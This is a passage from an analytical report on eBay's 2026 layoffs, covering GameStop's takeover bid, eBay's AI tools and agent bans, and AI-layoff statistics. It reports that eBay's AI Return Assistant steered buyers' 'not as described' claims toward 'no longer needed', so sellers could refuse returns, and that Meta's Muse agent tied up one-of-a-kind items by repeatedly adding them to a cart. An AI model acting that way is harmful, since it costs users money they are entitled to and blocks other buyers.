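To pay the cash part of its offer, GameStop had about $9.4 billion of its own and a letter from TD Securities about borrowing up to $20 billion more. The total of about $29.4 billion would be enough only if GameStop used nearly all of its own money. Fortune described the borrowing as a commitment from the bank, but GameStop's press release called the document a "highly-confident letter", meaning that the bank expects to be able to raise the money but doesn't promise to lend it.

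The shares were a bigger problem. GameStop was worth roughly $12 billion, so it would have had to issue new shares worth more than twice as much as all its existing ones. eBay's shareholders would have owned around 70% of the combined company. How much they received would have depended on GameStop's share price after the deal, when the company would have had far more debt and would have been trying to run a business several times its own size.

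### The plan to cut $2 billion

GameStop promised to reduce annual costs by $2 billion within 12 months of completing the purchase. It divided the savings among three departments:

| Department | Planned annual saving | GameStop's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | about $1.2 billion | eBay spent $2.4 billion in 2025 and gained only one million active buyers |
| General and administrative | about $500 million | The merged company could combine finance, personnel, legal, property and IT departments |
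| Product development | about $300 million | Costs rose 11% in 2025, while revenue rose 8% |

The $2 billion in savings is about 30% of eBay's annual operating expenses, based on the first half of 2026. The marketing cuts alone would have halved eBay's marketing budget. GameStop calculated that the savings would lift eBay's earnings per share from $4.26 to $7.79 in the first year. That increase is roughly $2 billion after tax, divided by eBay's existing number of shares, so the calculation seems to leave out the interest on the new debt. It also assumes that eBay could halve its marketing without losing sales.

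The press release did not give the number of job cuts. If all $800 million of the savings outside marketing came from pay, at $200,000 per person, that would mean 4,000 jobs, or more than a third of a workforce of 11,500. The number in those two departments would probably be lower, since their costs also include rent and outside professionals, but some marketing staff would have lost their jobs too.

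Cohen's comments suggested that he had large staff cuts in mind. In the May interview where he said eBay did not need 11,500 employees, he told the entrepreneur Justin Glow that a business like eBay "can be run from my house". This was obviously an exaggeration, but it shows that he saw the size of the workforce as a problem in itself, separate from the marketing budget, which was the main focus of his plan.

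eBay's third-quarter results gave both sides of the marketing argument something to use. The number of buyers barely grew outside the acquisitions even though eBay spent more, which is what Cohen had complained about. But buyers spent considerably more each, and a marketplace earns its fees on sales. Counting new buyers alone misses any marketing that persuades existing customers to come back.

### The rejection and the months since

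eBay confirmed the offer on 4 May. In the press release attached to eBay's *Form 8-K* (2026), the company said it had had no contact with GameStop about a deal before the proposal arrived. The board would consider what the offer was worth to shareholders, including the value of GameStop's shares, and whether GameStop could deliver a binding proposal. About a week later it turned the offer down as "neither credible nor attractive". The two adjectives correspond fairly closely to those two tests. Given the financing, doubts about whether GameStop could complete the purchase were reasonable.

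Cohen did not withdraw. GameStop raised its stake to about 9.8% by October and about 9.88% by early December, when it was worth a little under $5 billion. But his campaign had been fairly quiet for several months, according to *How eBay Could Still Profit From The $100 Million GameStop Auction* (Morton, 2026). Unconfirmed reports in August suggested that GameStop might prefer a joint venture to a full takeover.

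The dispute returned to the news on 2 December, when GameStop put a collection from the video game magazine Game Informer up for auction on eBay. *eBay shuts down GameStop's $100 million auction of the Game Informer Vault* (MacDonald, 2026) described it as a trove of gaming history that the magazine's editors had built up over three decades. Bids quickly reached $100 million and stopped there because eBay's site rejected anything higher. Cohen replied with a mock letter that called the bidding limit "neither credible nor attractive". On 4 December eBay said that it would remove the auction over an unspecified policy violation, and that GameStop had declined to use eBay's procedures for high-value sales.

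The auction has little to do with the job cuts, but GameStop filed Cohen's posts about it with the SEC as communications about its proposed acquisition of eBay. GameStop was therefore still treating the takeover as an active proposal, at least formally. In interviews that week, Iannone repeated the board's position.

Investors did not seem to expect a deal at $125 soon. When investors think a takeover is likely to go through, the target's shares usually trade close to the offer price. eBay's shares traded at $108.60 on the morning of 4 December, according to *EBAY*, a page on the company-filings tracker Earnings Feed. That was 13% below the offer, although they had touched $125.15 within the previous 30 days.

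### Did GameStop's pressure cause the October cut?

eBay has not said whether Cohen's proposals influenced the October cut, and it would have little reason to admit it if they had. There is a plausible case that they did. A board that rejects a 20% premium has to convince shareholders that they will do better by keeping their shares, and lower costs help to make that argument. Cohen had publicly called the workforce too large. Five months after his offer, with GameStop owning nearly a tenth of the company, eBay announced a bigger cut than the one in February.

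The February cut is the main reason for doubt. eBay announced it more than two months before the offer and gave almost the same reasons as in October. GameStop had begun buying shares three weeks before the February announcement, but it was not until May that it made the disclosure US rules require of investors who pass 5%. eBay could conceivably have noticed someone building a stake, but there is no evidence that it did. eBay had also cut jobs in 2023 and 2024, so it clearly did not need a hostile bidder to make it reduce its workforce.

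eBay's use of its money also doesn't look much like a response to Cohen. He wanted 60% of his proposed savings to come from sales and marketing, but eBay raised that budget by 23%. Companies fending off a bidder often buy back many more shares, but eBay's buybacks grew only from $625 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $689 million a year later. The job cuts also save far less than GameStop promised. Even if the February and October cuts together save $200,000 for each of 1,800 jobs, the total is $360 million a year, less than a fifth of GameStop's figure.

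GameStop could still have affected the size or timing of the October cut. Managers who were already planning to move money from staff to marketing might have chosen a 9% cut over a 6% one because GameStop, a large shareholder, was complaining about headcount. They might also have acted in October instead of waiting until the new year. No public evidence rules this out. But given its earlier layoffs and rising marketing bill, eBay would probably have made another round of cuts anyway, though perhaps a smaller one.

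## What AI does at eBay

Most of the AI tools that eBay promotes save time for sellers and shoppers, not for its own employees. The best-known tool drafts a listing from a photograph, a job sellers used to do themselves. eBay also uses AI in its own work, including vehicle checks and marketing, but it is hard to tell from the figures it promotes how much labour this saves. eBay restricts outside AI programs that shop on people's behalf. Such programs could weaken its advertising business and its hold on customers.

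A tool can directly replace an eBay employee only if it does work that an employee was doing, rather than work that sellers do.

| Use of AI | What goes in | What comes out | Whose work it mainly touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magical Listing | Photo of an item | Draft listing | Sellers' |
| Bulk listing | Photos of many items | Many draft listings | Sellers' |
| Card scanner | Image of a trading card | The card's identity and price information | Sellers' and buyers' |
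| Messaging assistant | Buyers' messages | Help with replies | Sellers' |
| Search and shopping agent | A request or a picture | Suggested items | Buyers' |
| Return Assistant | A buyer's answers and photos | A return request with a stated reason | Buyers', perhaps eBay's |
| Vehicle checks | Images of documents and the odometer | A comparison with official records | eBay's |
| Marketing emails | Information about customers | Personalised emails | eBay's |

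### Drafting listings

To list an item on eBay, a seller has to write a title, choose a category, fill in details such as brand and size, and set a price. With Magical Listing, eBay's AI listing tool, the seller starts with a photo. The AI identifies the item and suggests a title and details, which the seller can correct. In *eBay CEO Jamie Iannone’s playbook embraces Gen Z and a cautious approach*, an interview by Brady (2026), Iannone said the tool also guides sellers on price and shipping.

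Iannone told Brady that eBay sees "50% more listings per lister in the U.S." when people use the tool, and that these users sell more. He repeated the 50% figure at the Goldman Sachs conference in September, where he called AI a "real structural tailwind" for the company. Morton reported that he also said there that new sellers who use the tool are worth more to eBay over the time they stay.

The 50% figure may overstate the tool's effect, because sellers who use it may differ from those who don't. Suppose keen sellers list 12 items a month and casual sellers list 6, with or without AI. If 80% of the tool's users are keen sellers, but only 20% of non-users are, users will average 10.8 listings and non-users 7.2, a 50% gap even though the tool has no effect. eBay could avoid this problem by giving the tool to a random half of its sellers and comparing the two halves. Iannone's quoted remarks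 leave it unclear what comparison eBay made.

Some sellers who use the tool didn't choose it. eBay has been rolling out the latest version to new and reactivated sellers, some of whom can't find a way to turn it off. This reduces the bias from sellers choosing the tool themselves but may add another, since someone who has just opened or revived an account may be clearing out a wardrobe and would list a lot anyway.

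The figures for the whole marketplace suggest a much smaller effect. eBay had about 2.4 billion listings in the third quarter of 2025 (Morton, 2025, *eBay Q3 2025 Earnings*) and 2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Morton, 2026, *eBay Q2 2026 Earnings*), a rise of about 8%. This growth doesn't contradict Iannone, because professional sellers with large stocks probably account for most listings. eBay also reported double-digit growth in the number of US consumer sellers and in what they offered for sale. A useful listing tool could have contributed to that, but so could heavier marketing. Management said on the second-quarter call that Magical Listing had made listing faster and led to more sales per person who tried to list, but gave no percentages or baselines.

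Some sellers say the tool slows them down. *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints* (Morton, 2026) collects posts from one week in September. One seller said correcting the AI's mistakes took about three times as long as the old process. Another user's mother could not finish a listing because the AI had put girls' clothing into baby and toddler sizes. The family got around this by taking a photo of nothing, so the AI could not identify an item, and deleting it afterwards. A seller of collectible books planned to go back to listing on a computer.

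These accounts can't show how common the errors are, because people who post complaints aren't a representative sample. But Morton's own test earlier in the year produced a similar error. The tool identified a sea turtle mousepad as a ceramic plaque, and the title and details were wrong too because they depend on that first identification. eBay has not publicly explained exactly which sellers get the new version or how it defines a reactivated seller. Morton (2026) reported in *eBay Promotes Existing Magical Listing AI As "New," Then Backtracks* that in November eBay promoted the existing tool as new and then revised its press release.

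eBay introduced its bulk listing tool in 2024 for sellers with many items to list at once. At its seller event in autumn 2026, the company announced better photo recognition and new options for organising listings. Morton described these changes as part of a continuing effort to fix the tool's problems.

eBay offers trading card collectors a scanner that identifies a card and helps them understand its price before they list or buy. On its second-quarter call, eBay (2026) said that the scanner had left beta testing and passed 80 million scans in total. That total shows heavy use, but it does not measure accuracy, time saved or the number of users, since a single collector may scan hundreds of cards.

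When these tools work, sellers save time and eBay earns fees on any extra sales. The tools could even add work for eBay's staff, since more listings bring more questions and disputes.

### Search and eBay's own shopping agent

For buyers, eBay has used AI mainly to make searching easier. They can search with a picture, and in 2025 eBay connected this feature to Apple's Visual Intelligence, which lets people look up things they point their iPhone camera at. eBay has also invested in natural language search, where a buyer describes an item in an ordinary sentence instead of choosing keywords.

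A shopping agent is an AI program that searches for goods, and sometimes buys them, on a person's behalf. eBay began introducing its own in May 2025. At a conference covered by Fortune (2025), an eBay executive spoke of bringing the joy of treasure hunting in physical shops to the internet. This is a sensible aim for a site with billions of listings, many for used or unusual items that a buyer might not think to search for.

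In October 2025, the agent was still in a test so limited that most users had not seen it, according to Morton. An AI assistant has appeared as a floating button in eBay's mobile app. Users quoted in Value Added Resource's *eBay Encourages Buyers & Sellers To Use AI For The Holidays* asked how to get rid of it. Another user, who had found no way to turn it off, suggested shaking the phone to bring up a feedback form.

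eBay has also developed its own language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Its researchers trained one family, LiLiuM, from scratch, and adapted Meta's Llama models to online shopping. A marketplace has plenty of material for this in its listings and its users' behaviour. On 19 October 2026, the day before Iannone's memo, Morton (2026), in *eBay Expands Automated Monitoring, AI Training Disclosures In Global Privacy Policy Update*, reported that eBay had expanded what it tells users about training AI on their data. The same update gave more detail on automated monitoring of content, which could reduce the work of eBay's moderators. But a fuller disclosure doesn't mean that either practice is new.

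### Automated customer service

Customer service involves buyers, sellers and eBay's staff, so it is harder to tell whose work a tool reduces. The messaging assistant is mostly for sellers. eBay (2025) presented the assistant at seller events as one of several features to simplify selling.

The Return Assistant, which eBay was rolling out in the autumn of 2026, could affect eBay's own staff more. It replaces the usual return form with a chat. The buyer explains what is wrong, and the AI asks follow-up questions and suggests answers, apparently based on the original listing.

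The reason the buyer ends up giving matters a great deal. If an item doesn't match its description, eBay's Money Back Guarantee should cover the buyer even when the seller doesn't accept returns. If the buyer has simply changed their mind, the seller's own policy applies and the seller may refuse. Morton (2026), in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, found users who said that the chat had moved them from the first group to the second. ("INAD" stands for "item not as described".)

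One buyer ordered a men's jacket and received a women's jacket of a different model. They chose "not as described", but none of the follow-up answers matched the problem, so they picked the closest one, which was about fit. The seller refused the return, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour.

Later tests support part of the buyer's complaint, though the buyer might have made a mistake, as other users suggested. When the buyer again selected "not as described" for another purchase, the suggested answers included "No longer need it". Another user chose to continue without photos, under the seller's policy, and reached a request with "No longer needed" as the reason. These tests show how a valid claim can end up in the wrong category, but not how often that happens.

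The assistant may not save eBay much labour, because buyers could already choose a reason for a return from a menu without talking to anyone. It would save some if it collected photos and facts that support staff would otherwise request. It could also create work if buyers whose claims it misfiles contact eBay to appeal. Comparing the number of returns that reach staff before and after the change would show which effect is larger.

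### AI in eBay's own work

Vehicle sales are the clearest case of AI doing work at eBay that people would otherwise do. When someone buys a car through eBay's secure purchase service, AI and other automation compare images of the title document, the vehicle identification number and the odometer with official records and the sale papers. Iannone said on the second-quarter call that this now takes "significantly less manual intervention". The automation, together with broader improvements to the process, had helped cut the average time to pickup from over two weeks to roughly four days.

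The time to pickup doesn't measure labour, though, because papers may sit in a queue for much of a two-week wait. The newer vehicle business is also small. Iannone put it at an annual rate of hundreds of millions of dollars, while eBay handles more than $20 billion of goods a quarter. Even a large reduction in the work of vehicle checks would therefore affect few of eBay's employees.

In marketing, eBay has used AI to write personalised emails to customers in the US and UK. The emails increased "quality visits" to the site by more than 40%, according to the stock research publisher StockStory (2025). Again, this figure measures how customers responded, not how much time marketers saved. Much of this was work that eBay's staff had never done, because they could not have written separate emails to millions of customers by hand.

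AI could probably save eBay more of its own labour in software development than in any other area. Product development, which includes engineers' pay, cost eBay $423 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 15% of revenue. Product development staff also received almost half of the company's share-based pay. Product development costs were 13% higher than a year earlier, so if AI was already making engineers more productive, eBay was not yet spending less on them. It may have used the extra capacity to build more.

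The most useful measures of AI's effect on eBay's workforce would be the share of code that AI writes, the number of support contacts it handles without staff, and the money it saves. Listings per seller, card scans and email visits measure none of these. Even the share of code would be an imperfect guide, because engineers also plan, test and repair software, and may take on more projects when they can write code faster.

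### Why eBay restricts outside shopping agents

Since 20 February 2026, eBay's user agreement has explicitly banned shopping agents that buy without a person checking the order, unless eBay has given permission. The update mostly spelled out an existing rule. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* shows that the old agreement already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of using the site without permission. The new one adds "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (programs that run on large language models) and any process that tries to place orders "without human review".

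eBay had also taken a technical step in the autumn of 2025. It added such agents to its robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated visitors it does not want. The file named companies including Perplexity and Anthropic, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so a ban in the user agreement gives eBay a firmer basis for acting against people who ignore it.

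AI shopping agents threaten eBay's income in part because they could reduce its advertising revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, sellers were advertising nearly 1.3 billion of eBay's 2.6 billion listings. An agent that goes straight to the best match is shown fewer ads and gives eBay fewer chances to suggest other items, as EcomCrew's *eBay Joins Amazon in the Great AI Shop-Bot Ban* explained.

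The second threat, losing the customer relationship, is potentially larger. eBay earns roughly $14 on every $100 of goods sold, and about $2.70 of that came from advertising in the second quarter. If an agent buys on eBay without clicking an ad, eBay loses at most the advertising part on an average sale, but it loses the whole $14 if the agent compares sites and buys elsewhere. A shopper who always starts with an agent may also stop caring which site the goods come from. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a similar conflict at Amazon as part of an industry fight over who will control the customer relationship.

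eBay has reasons to be careful that have nothing to do with its own income. Many second-hand items are one of a kind, so an agent that reserves one stops everybody else from buying it. In October 2026 The Verge found that Muse, Meta's AI agent, could do this on The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer goods, by repeatedly adding an item to a user's cart. Mingas (2026), in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, gave eBay's aim as protecting both human buyers' experience and revenue from uncontrolled bots.

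### OpenAI and the exceptions to the ban

eBay can still allow partners' agents, because the ban exempts agents that have its permission. eBay had worked with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on a trial of Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* therefore presumed that the ban would not apply to ChatGPT. In October 2025 Iannone said that eBay was testing both its own shopping agent and "third-party agents from companies like OpenAI", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported.

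Competitors Etsy, Shopify and Walmart had gone further by then, signing deals with OpenAI for Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. When an analyst asked about such partnerships on eBay's third-quarter call in 2025, Iannone avoided saying whether eBay would do the same.

eBay does want AI systems to find its listings. In its holiday press release it said it was working with ChatGPT and other partners to make them accessible to outside agents. A spokesperson quoted in Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) said that eBay was also rewriting some of its pages so that language models could understand them better, for example as lists of questions and answers. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, expected eBay and other retailers to work with AI companies that agree to a partnership and refuse everyone else.

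In November 2026 eBay's restrictions affected an agent that was only browsing. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) summarised a report in The Verge about a reader who had used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale on eBay, until the agent lost access. When The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that copied eBay's listings, so eBay could lose visitors without keeping its listings away from the agent.

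eBay spokesperson Sybille St. Arromand said that this was not a blanket ban. eBay permits AI search, discovery and some help with navigation, but blocks unauthorised scraping, including the collection of data to train AI models. It was also talking to potential partners about how outside agents could bring in new customers. That could be valuable, given how slowly the core marketplace is gaining buyers.

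eBay did not explain why Muse had lost access, and the rule St. Arromand described doesn't settle it. For the shopper, a daily list of watches is a way of discovering items. For eBay's systems, it may look much like scraping, because in both cases a program reads many pages automatically. eBay's approach falls between Amazon's, which keeps outside agents out altogether, and that of Shopify, which has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to agents that can buy.

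## Whether AI caused the cuts

No public evidence shows that AI took over the work of the people eBay dismissed in 2026. Some of the savings may well pay for AI, but their use for marketing and Depop is better documented. eBay did not give AI as a reason in its published statements about the two cuts, so neither is an AI-attributed layoff, meaning a job cut that the employer attributes to AI. These statements don't settle whether AI caused the cuts, because employers can have reasons to exaggerate or hide its role.

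### Four meanings of "AI-linked"

A layoff can be "AI-linked" in at least four senses, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | What would show it | What is known about eBay |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement: AI does work that the dismissed staff used to do | Job titles that match tasks AI has taken over, and no new hiring for the same work | Engineers were among those cut in February, but there are no figures on labour saved |
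| Funding: the savings pay for AI | Budgets or statements that tie the savings to AI spending | AI was one of several growth areas that eBay pitched to investors |
| Market change: AI alters the business and the company reorganises in response | Lost sales or traffic, or executives who give this as the reason | eBay restricts outside shopping agents, but its sales are growing fast |
| Labelling: the employer or the press presents the cut as an AI story | The wording of announcements and articles | Some February coverage mentioned AI, but eBay's quoted statements did not |

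AI can replace workers without being able to do anyone's whole job. If AI tools let every employee get 10% more done, a company could do the same work with about 9% fewer people. The October cut was also about 9%, which is a coincidence but shows how small a gain would be enough. Outsiders would struggle to notice a 10% improvement spread across thousands of employees, so the lack of visible replacement at eBay is only weak evidence that AI didn't replace workers there.

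If AI replaced any workers at eBay, it most likely did so in software engineering. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *eBay Lays Off 6% of Workforce Amid $1.2B Depop Deal* that eBay had rolled out AI tools internally, and the February cut included engineering jobs in California. But employees also said that some jobs were moving abroad. If an engineer in India now does the work, AI has not fully replaced the engineer who left. Job advertisements could help separate the two explanations. If eBay doesn't advertise similar jobs anywhere, and its software teams still produce as much as before, replacement by AI becomes much more plausible.

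The idea that eBay cut jobs to help pay for AI is easier to believe, and it doesn't depend on AI being able to do anyone's job. A company can dismiss staff to pay for AI that later disappoints. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that publishes the best-known count of US layoffs, said of April's figures that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" (CME Group, 2026). At eBay, however, AI was only one of the growth areas that executives named to investors in September. The company's results have no separate line for AI spending, and the spending increase they do show is in marketing.

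The case that AI led to the cuts by changing eBay's market is weaker. eBay could eventually lose advertising income and customers to outside AI shopping agents, but its advertising revenue rose 16% in the third quarter. The company might have reorganised in anticipation of such losses, but that reason does not appear in the quoted parts of the memo or in the chief financial officer's reported remarks.

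### How AI entered the coverage of eBay

The link between AI and eBay's job cuts goes back to February. The day after eBay announced that it would cut 800 jobs, Abdullahi wrote on the technology site TechRepublic that the company had been investing heavily in AI "while trimming headcount". Abdullahi also mentioned eBay's work with OpenAI and suggested that the company was preparing to compete with its rivals in a leaner, more technology-centred way, but did not claim that AI had caused the cut and gave at least as much space to Depop.

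Eurofound went further and described the cuts as "driven by" a realignment towards AI and Depop. Its entry is second-hand, so an observation about where eBay was investing could have been restated as a cause. Even if the entry is accurate, it supports calling the cuts "AI-linked" only in the sense that they helped fund investment in AI.

HCAMag listed eBay among employers that had announced cuts in early 2026, including Amazon, Citi, Meta, Workday, Nike, Pinterest and Target. It wrote that many of them cited efficiency gains from AI, restructuring or "strategic focus". That is accurate about the group, but it doesn't separate the employers' reasons, so a reader could easily think eBay had blamed AI. eBay had talked only about reinvestment and priorities, whereas Pinterest did attribute its cuts partly to AI, according to CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring*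 (2026).

The October reports gave the link less support. Betz described the aims as streamlining operations and focusing on growth areas. In *eBay streicht erneut Hunderte Jobs*, written for the German technology site mobiFlip, Hesse (2026) found it most remarkable that eBay was cutting jobs without an obvious crisis, and did not mention AI. Morton, who follows eBay more closely than most reporters, mentioned jobs moving overseas, the Depop purchase and GameStop's criticism of eBay's staffing, but not AI. Calling the October cut AI-linked therefore relies mostly on context. eBay is a technology company that talks a lot about AI, and it cut jobs in a year when many such companies were blaming AI for their layoffs.

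### The rival explanations

Why eBay wanted to spend less on staff is a separate question from how it could manage without about 1,000 employees.

The best-supported explanation for the cuts is that eBay was protecting its profit margin while marketing costs rose. Pressure from GameStop may have added to the October cut, but it can't explain the February one.

An acquisition can lead to job cuts because the buyer needs money for the new business or because it ends up with two teams doing the same job. Only the need for money could apply to the February cuts, because eBay had agreed to buy Depop just a week earlier and would not own it for another five months. By October, eBay had owned Depop for about 12 weeks, so some of the cuts could involve duplicate jobs in areas such as finance or legal work, though eBay has not reported any. Overlap is unlikely to explain most of the 1,000 job cuts,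 because Depop operates as a separate marketplace that eBay is trying to expand.

It is harder to tell how eBay will manage with the jobs gone. It could drop projects, ask the remaining staff to do more, move work to cheaper countries or use AI. The evidence is strongest for offshoring, because eBay's foreign workforce grew in 2025 and the company had earlier moved research jobs from Israel to India. But eBay could combine these methods. If a smaller engineering team in India with good AI tools replaced a larger one in California, both offshoring and AI would help explain the cuts.

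A wish to protect its margin explains why eBay wanted the savings, but AI could still have helped make them possible. The evidence that it did is much thinner than the evidence for the financial motive.

### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Most figures for AI layoffs in the US come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, place and reason. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. According to CME Group (2026), the count uses mass layoff data from state labour departments and should be treated with caution, partly because it doesn't distinguish cuts planned for the short term from others.

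The monthly AI figures vary enormously. The table combines several of Challenger's 2026 reports:

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

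April, May and November together account for 57% of the year's AI total. A few large announcements can probably cause swings like these. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in the *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble (P&G) said in November it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. P&G is based in Ohio, where announced cuts rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Cuts by consumer products companies rose to 16,807 from 2,304. P&G's plan probably explains most of both increases, and it may account for more than half of November's AI total. Many of those jobs could last several more years.

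Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) lists job cuts under 25 reasons, and the figures add up exactly to the total, so each job is counted under only one reason. If a company says that weak sales and AI both led it to cut 1,000 jobs, the count of AI cuts will include either all 1,000 or none.

Challenger also explains some borderline decisions in the report. Visa attributed a 7% reduction to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger listed those cuts under AI. It uses another category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI. That category includes 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. A union said AI software had replaced the nurses, while the hospital's leaders called that description misleading.

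eBay's cuts would almost certainly go under "Restructuring", which covered 57,476 jobs from January to July. Since eBay did not mention new technology in either of its 2026 statements, even the "possibly AI" category would be a poor fit.

Challenger's October figures support this. The firm attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI that month, across all employers. If that total had included eBay's 1,000 to 1,107 jobs, all other employers would have accounted for at most 265. The simpler explanation is that Challenger did not attribute eBay's cuts to AI, although so few cuts elsewhere would be possible in a quiet month. Outlets that group eBay with AI layoffs and also cite Challenger's totals are therefore probably using two different definitions.

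Stated reasons also seem to be a poor guide to offshoring. In the same table, "Relocation (International)" accounted for only 686 of the 477,033 cuts through July, or about one in 700. American companies almost certainly moved more jobs abroad than that, but they rarely give that as the reason for a layoff. We can therefore infer little from eBay's silence on offshoring in 2026, and not much more from its silence on AI.

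### New York's question about AI

States have started to ask employers whether layoffs are related to AI. In 2025, New York began requiring companies that file a WARN notice to disclose this. A year later, no notice had cited AI, according to Giella's Newsweek article *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

Zero is surprisingly low compared with Challenger's count, even though the comparison is rough. The firm recorded 22,620 job cuts in New York from January to July 2026. If AI's share there had matched the national 24%, it would have accounted for about 5,300 of them. The comparison is rough because WARN notices cover only larger layoffs and the employers that cite AI are concentrated in the technology industry, much of it on the West Coast.

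Giella gives two possible explanations: AI isn't driving layoffs, or employers aren't reporting the reasons accurately. Employers may also be answering different questions for investors and for the state. A company that moves money from wages to AI can tell investors that the cut is part of its AI strategy, then truthfully say on a state form that AI did not replace anybody. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is specific guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

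California, where eBay has its headquarters, will soon also require additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 951, on 30 September. It also requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of such job losses, but leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged.

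eBay announced the October cut only 20 days after Newsom signed the law, but the new rule takes effect in July 2027, and eBay expects to have substantially finished by March. It will therefore probably never have to answer the question for this round. If it makes another large cut in San Jose after July 2027, it will.

A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 also covers this question in WARN notices. New York legislators have passed a separate bill that would require private employers to report how AI is affecting the state's workforce. Supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A bill in Congress would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the federal Department of Labor. Such reports would be more useful than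 a checkbox if companies had to say which tasks AI had taken over.

### Employers that did name AI

Visa and P&G both tied their reductions to AI in a way that eBay did not. Visa connected its 7% cut to AI changing how people work. P&G named AI among the reasons for its plan to shrink product supply, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The P&G jobs at stake can also be roughly identified. eBay has not said which work it expects to do differently after either of its cuts.

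Both companies were largely describing the future, though. Visa expected AI to reshape work, and P&G gave itself until 2030. Their statements are evidence of what managers believe AI will do, not of what it has already done. If the tools fall short, these companies may have to hire again or keep more staff than planned. So the same test for replacement applies even when an employer names AI outright.

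PayPal, which was once part of eBay, falls between these cases. It plans to cut about 20% of its workforce (roughly 4,760 of 23,800 people). PayPal said the restructuring was meant to make it more efficient and move resources to areas important for growth, including AI (Chowdhury, 2026, *PayPal layoffs expand*). This makes the cuts "AI-linked" in the funding sense, which doesn't mean that AI is doing the work of the people who leave. eBay gave a similar explanation but didn't name AI as an area that would receive the money.

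eBay was beating its own forecasts, while PayPal's first-quarter results had disappointed investors and its new chief executive had a mandate to simplify the business. PayPal expects its cost-cutting to save about $1.5 billion over two to three years. It had plenty of reason to cut jobs without AI, which is a good argument against treating a mention of AI as the whole explanation.

PayPal's California notice for 251 job losses in San Jose included more than 50 senior software engineers, nearly 50 directors and more than 40 senior managers. A company mainly automating routine tasks would probably cut more junior staff. This list looks more like an attempt to remove expensive layers of management, although AI coding tools may have made it easier to work with fewer senior engineers. The job titles in an eBay notice for October could be checked in the same way.

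### What labour market data show

Economists can also look for AI's effects across the whole labour market, without relying on what employers say. In a statement quoted in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, rejected claims that large numbers of people are losing their jobs to AI: "We are not seeing that in the labor data." Her statement came without figures, so it carries less weight than a published study.

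CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes several studies that found no large-scale unemployment from AI so far. The studies did find that layoffs were more common at large companies that had adopted AI, and that early-career employees were more affected than others. The article does not name the studies or give their figures. The higher rate of layoffs at these large companies could also have another cause, since companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut more jobs with or without AI.

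These findings are compatible, because an effect can be real for some groups and still too small to show up in national figures. The US has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. Even if AI caused all 142,393 of the job cuts that employers attributed to it in 2026, those cuts would equal about 0.09% of the total. If none of the people who lost those jobs had found new work, the unemployment rate would be less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

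In the latest official figures, employers shed 6,000 jobs in November when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month's figures could reflect many things and are almost no evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

Hiring plans are a better sign that companies are changing the kind of staff they want. Technology companies announced 149,023 job cuts from January to July, 67% more than a year earlier. Their announced hiring more than tripled, to 17,231, though the cuts were still almost nine times as large. Companies may be replacing some dismissed employees with people who have other skills, as eBay suggested in February when it said it would keep hiring in key areas.

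National data can't show whether AI caused one company's cuts. AI could be changing the labour market without having influenced eBay, or it could have helped eBay cut 1,000 jobs without a visible effect on the statistics. The studies suggest that if AI played a large part, one might expect cuts among eBay's junior staff, in jobs whose tasks AI tools can do. Heavy cuts among managers, or in teams whose jobs soon reappear abroad, would suggest other causes.

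### AI washing, and the opposite

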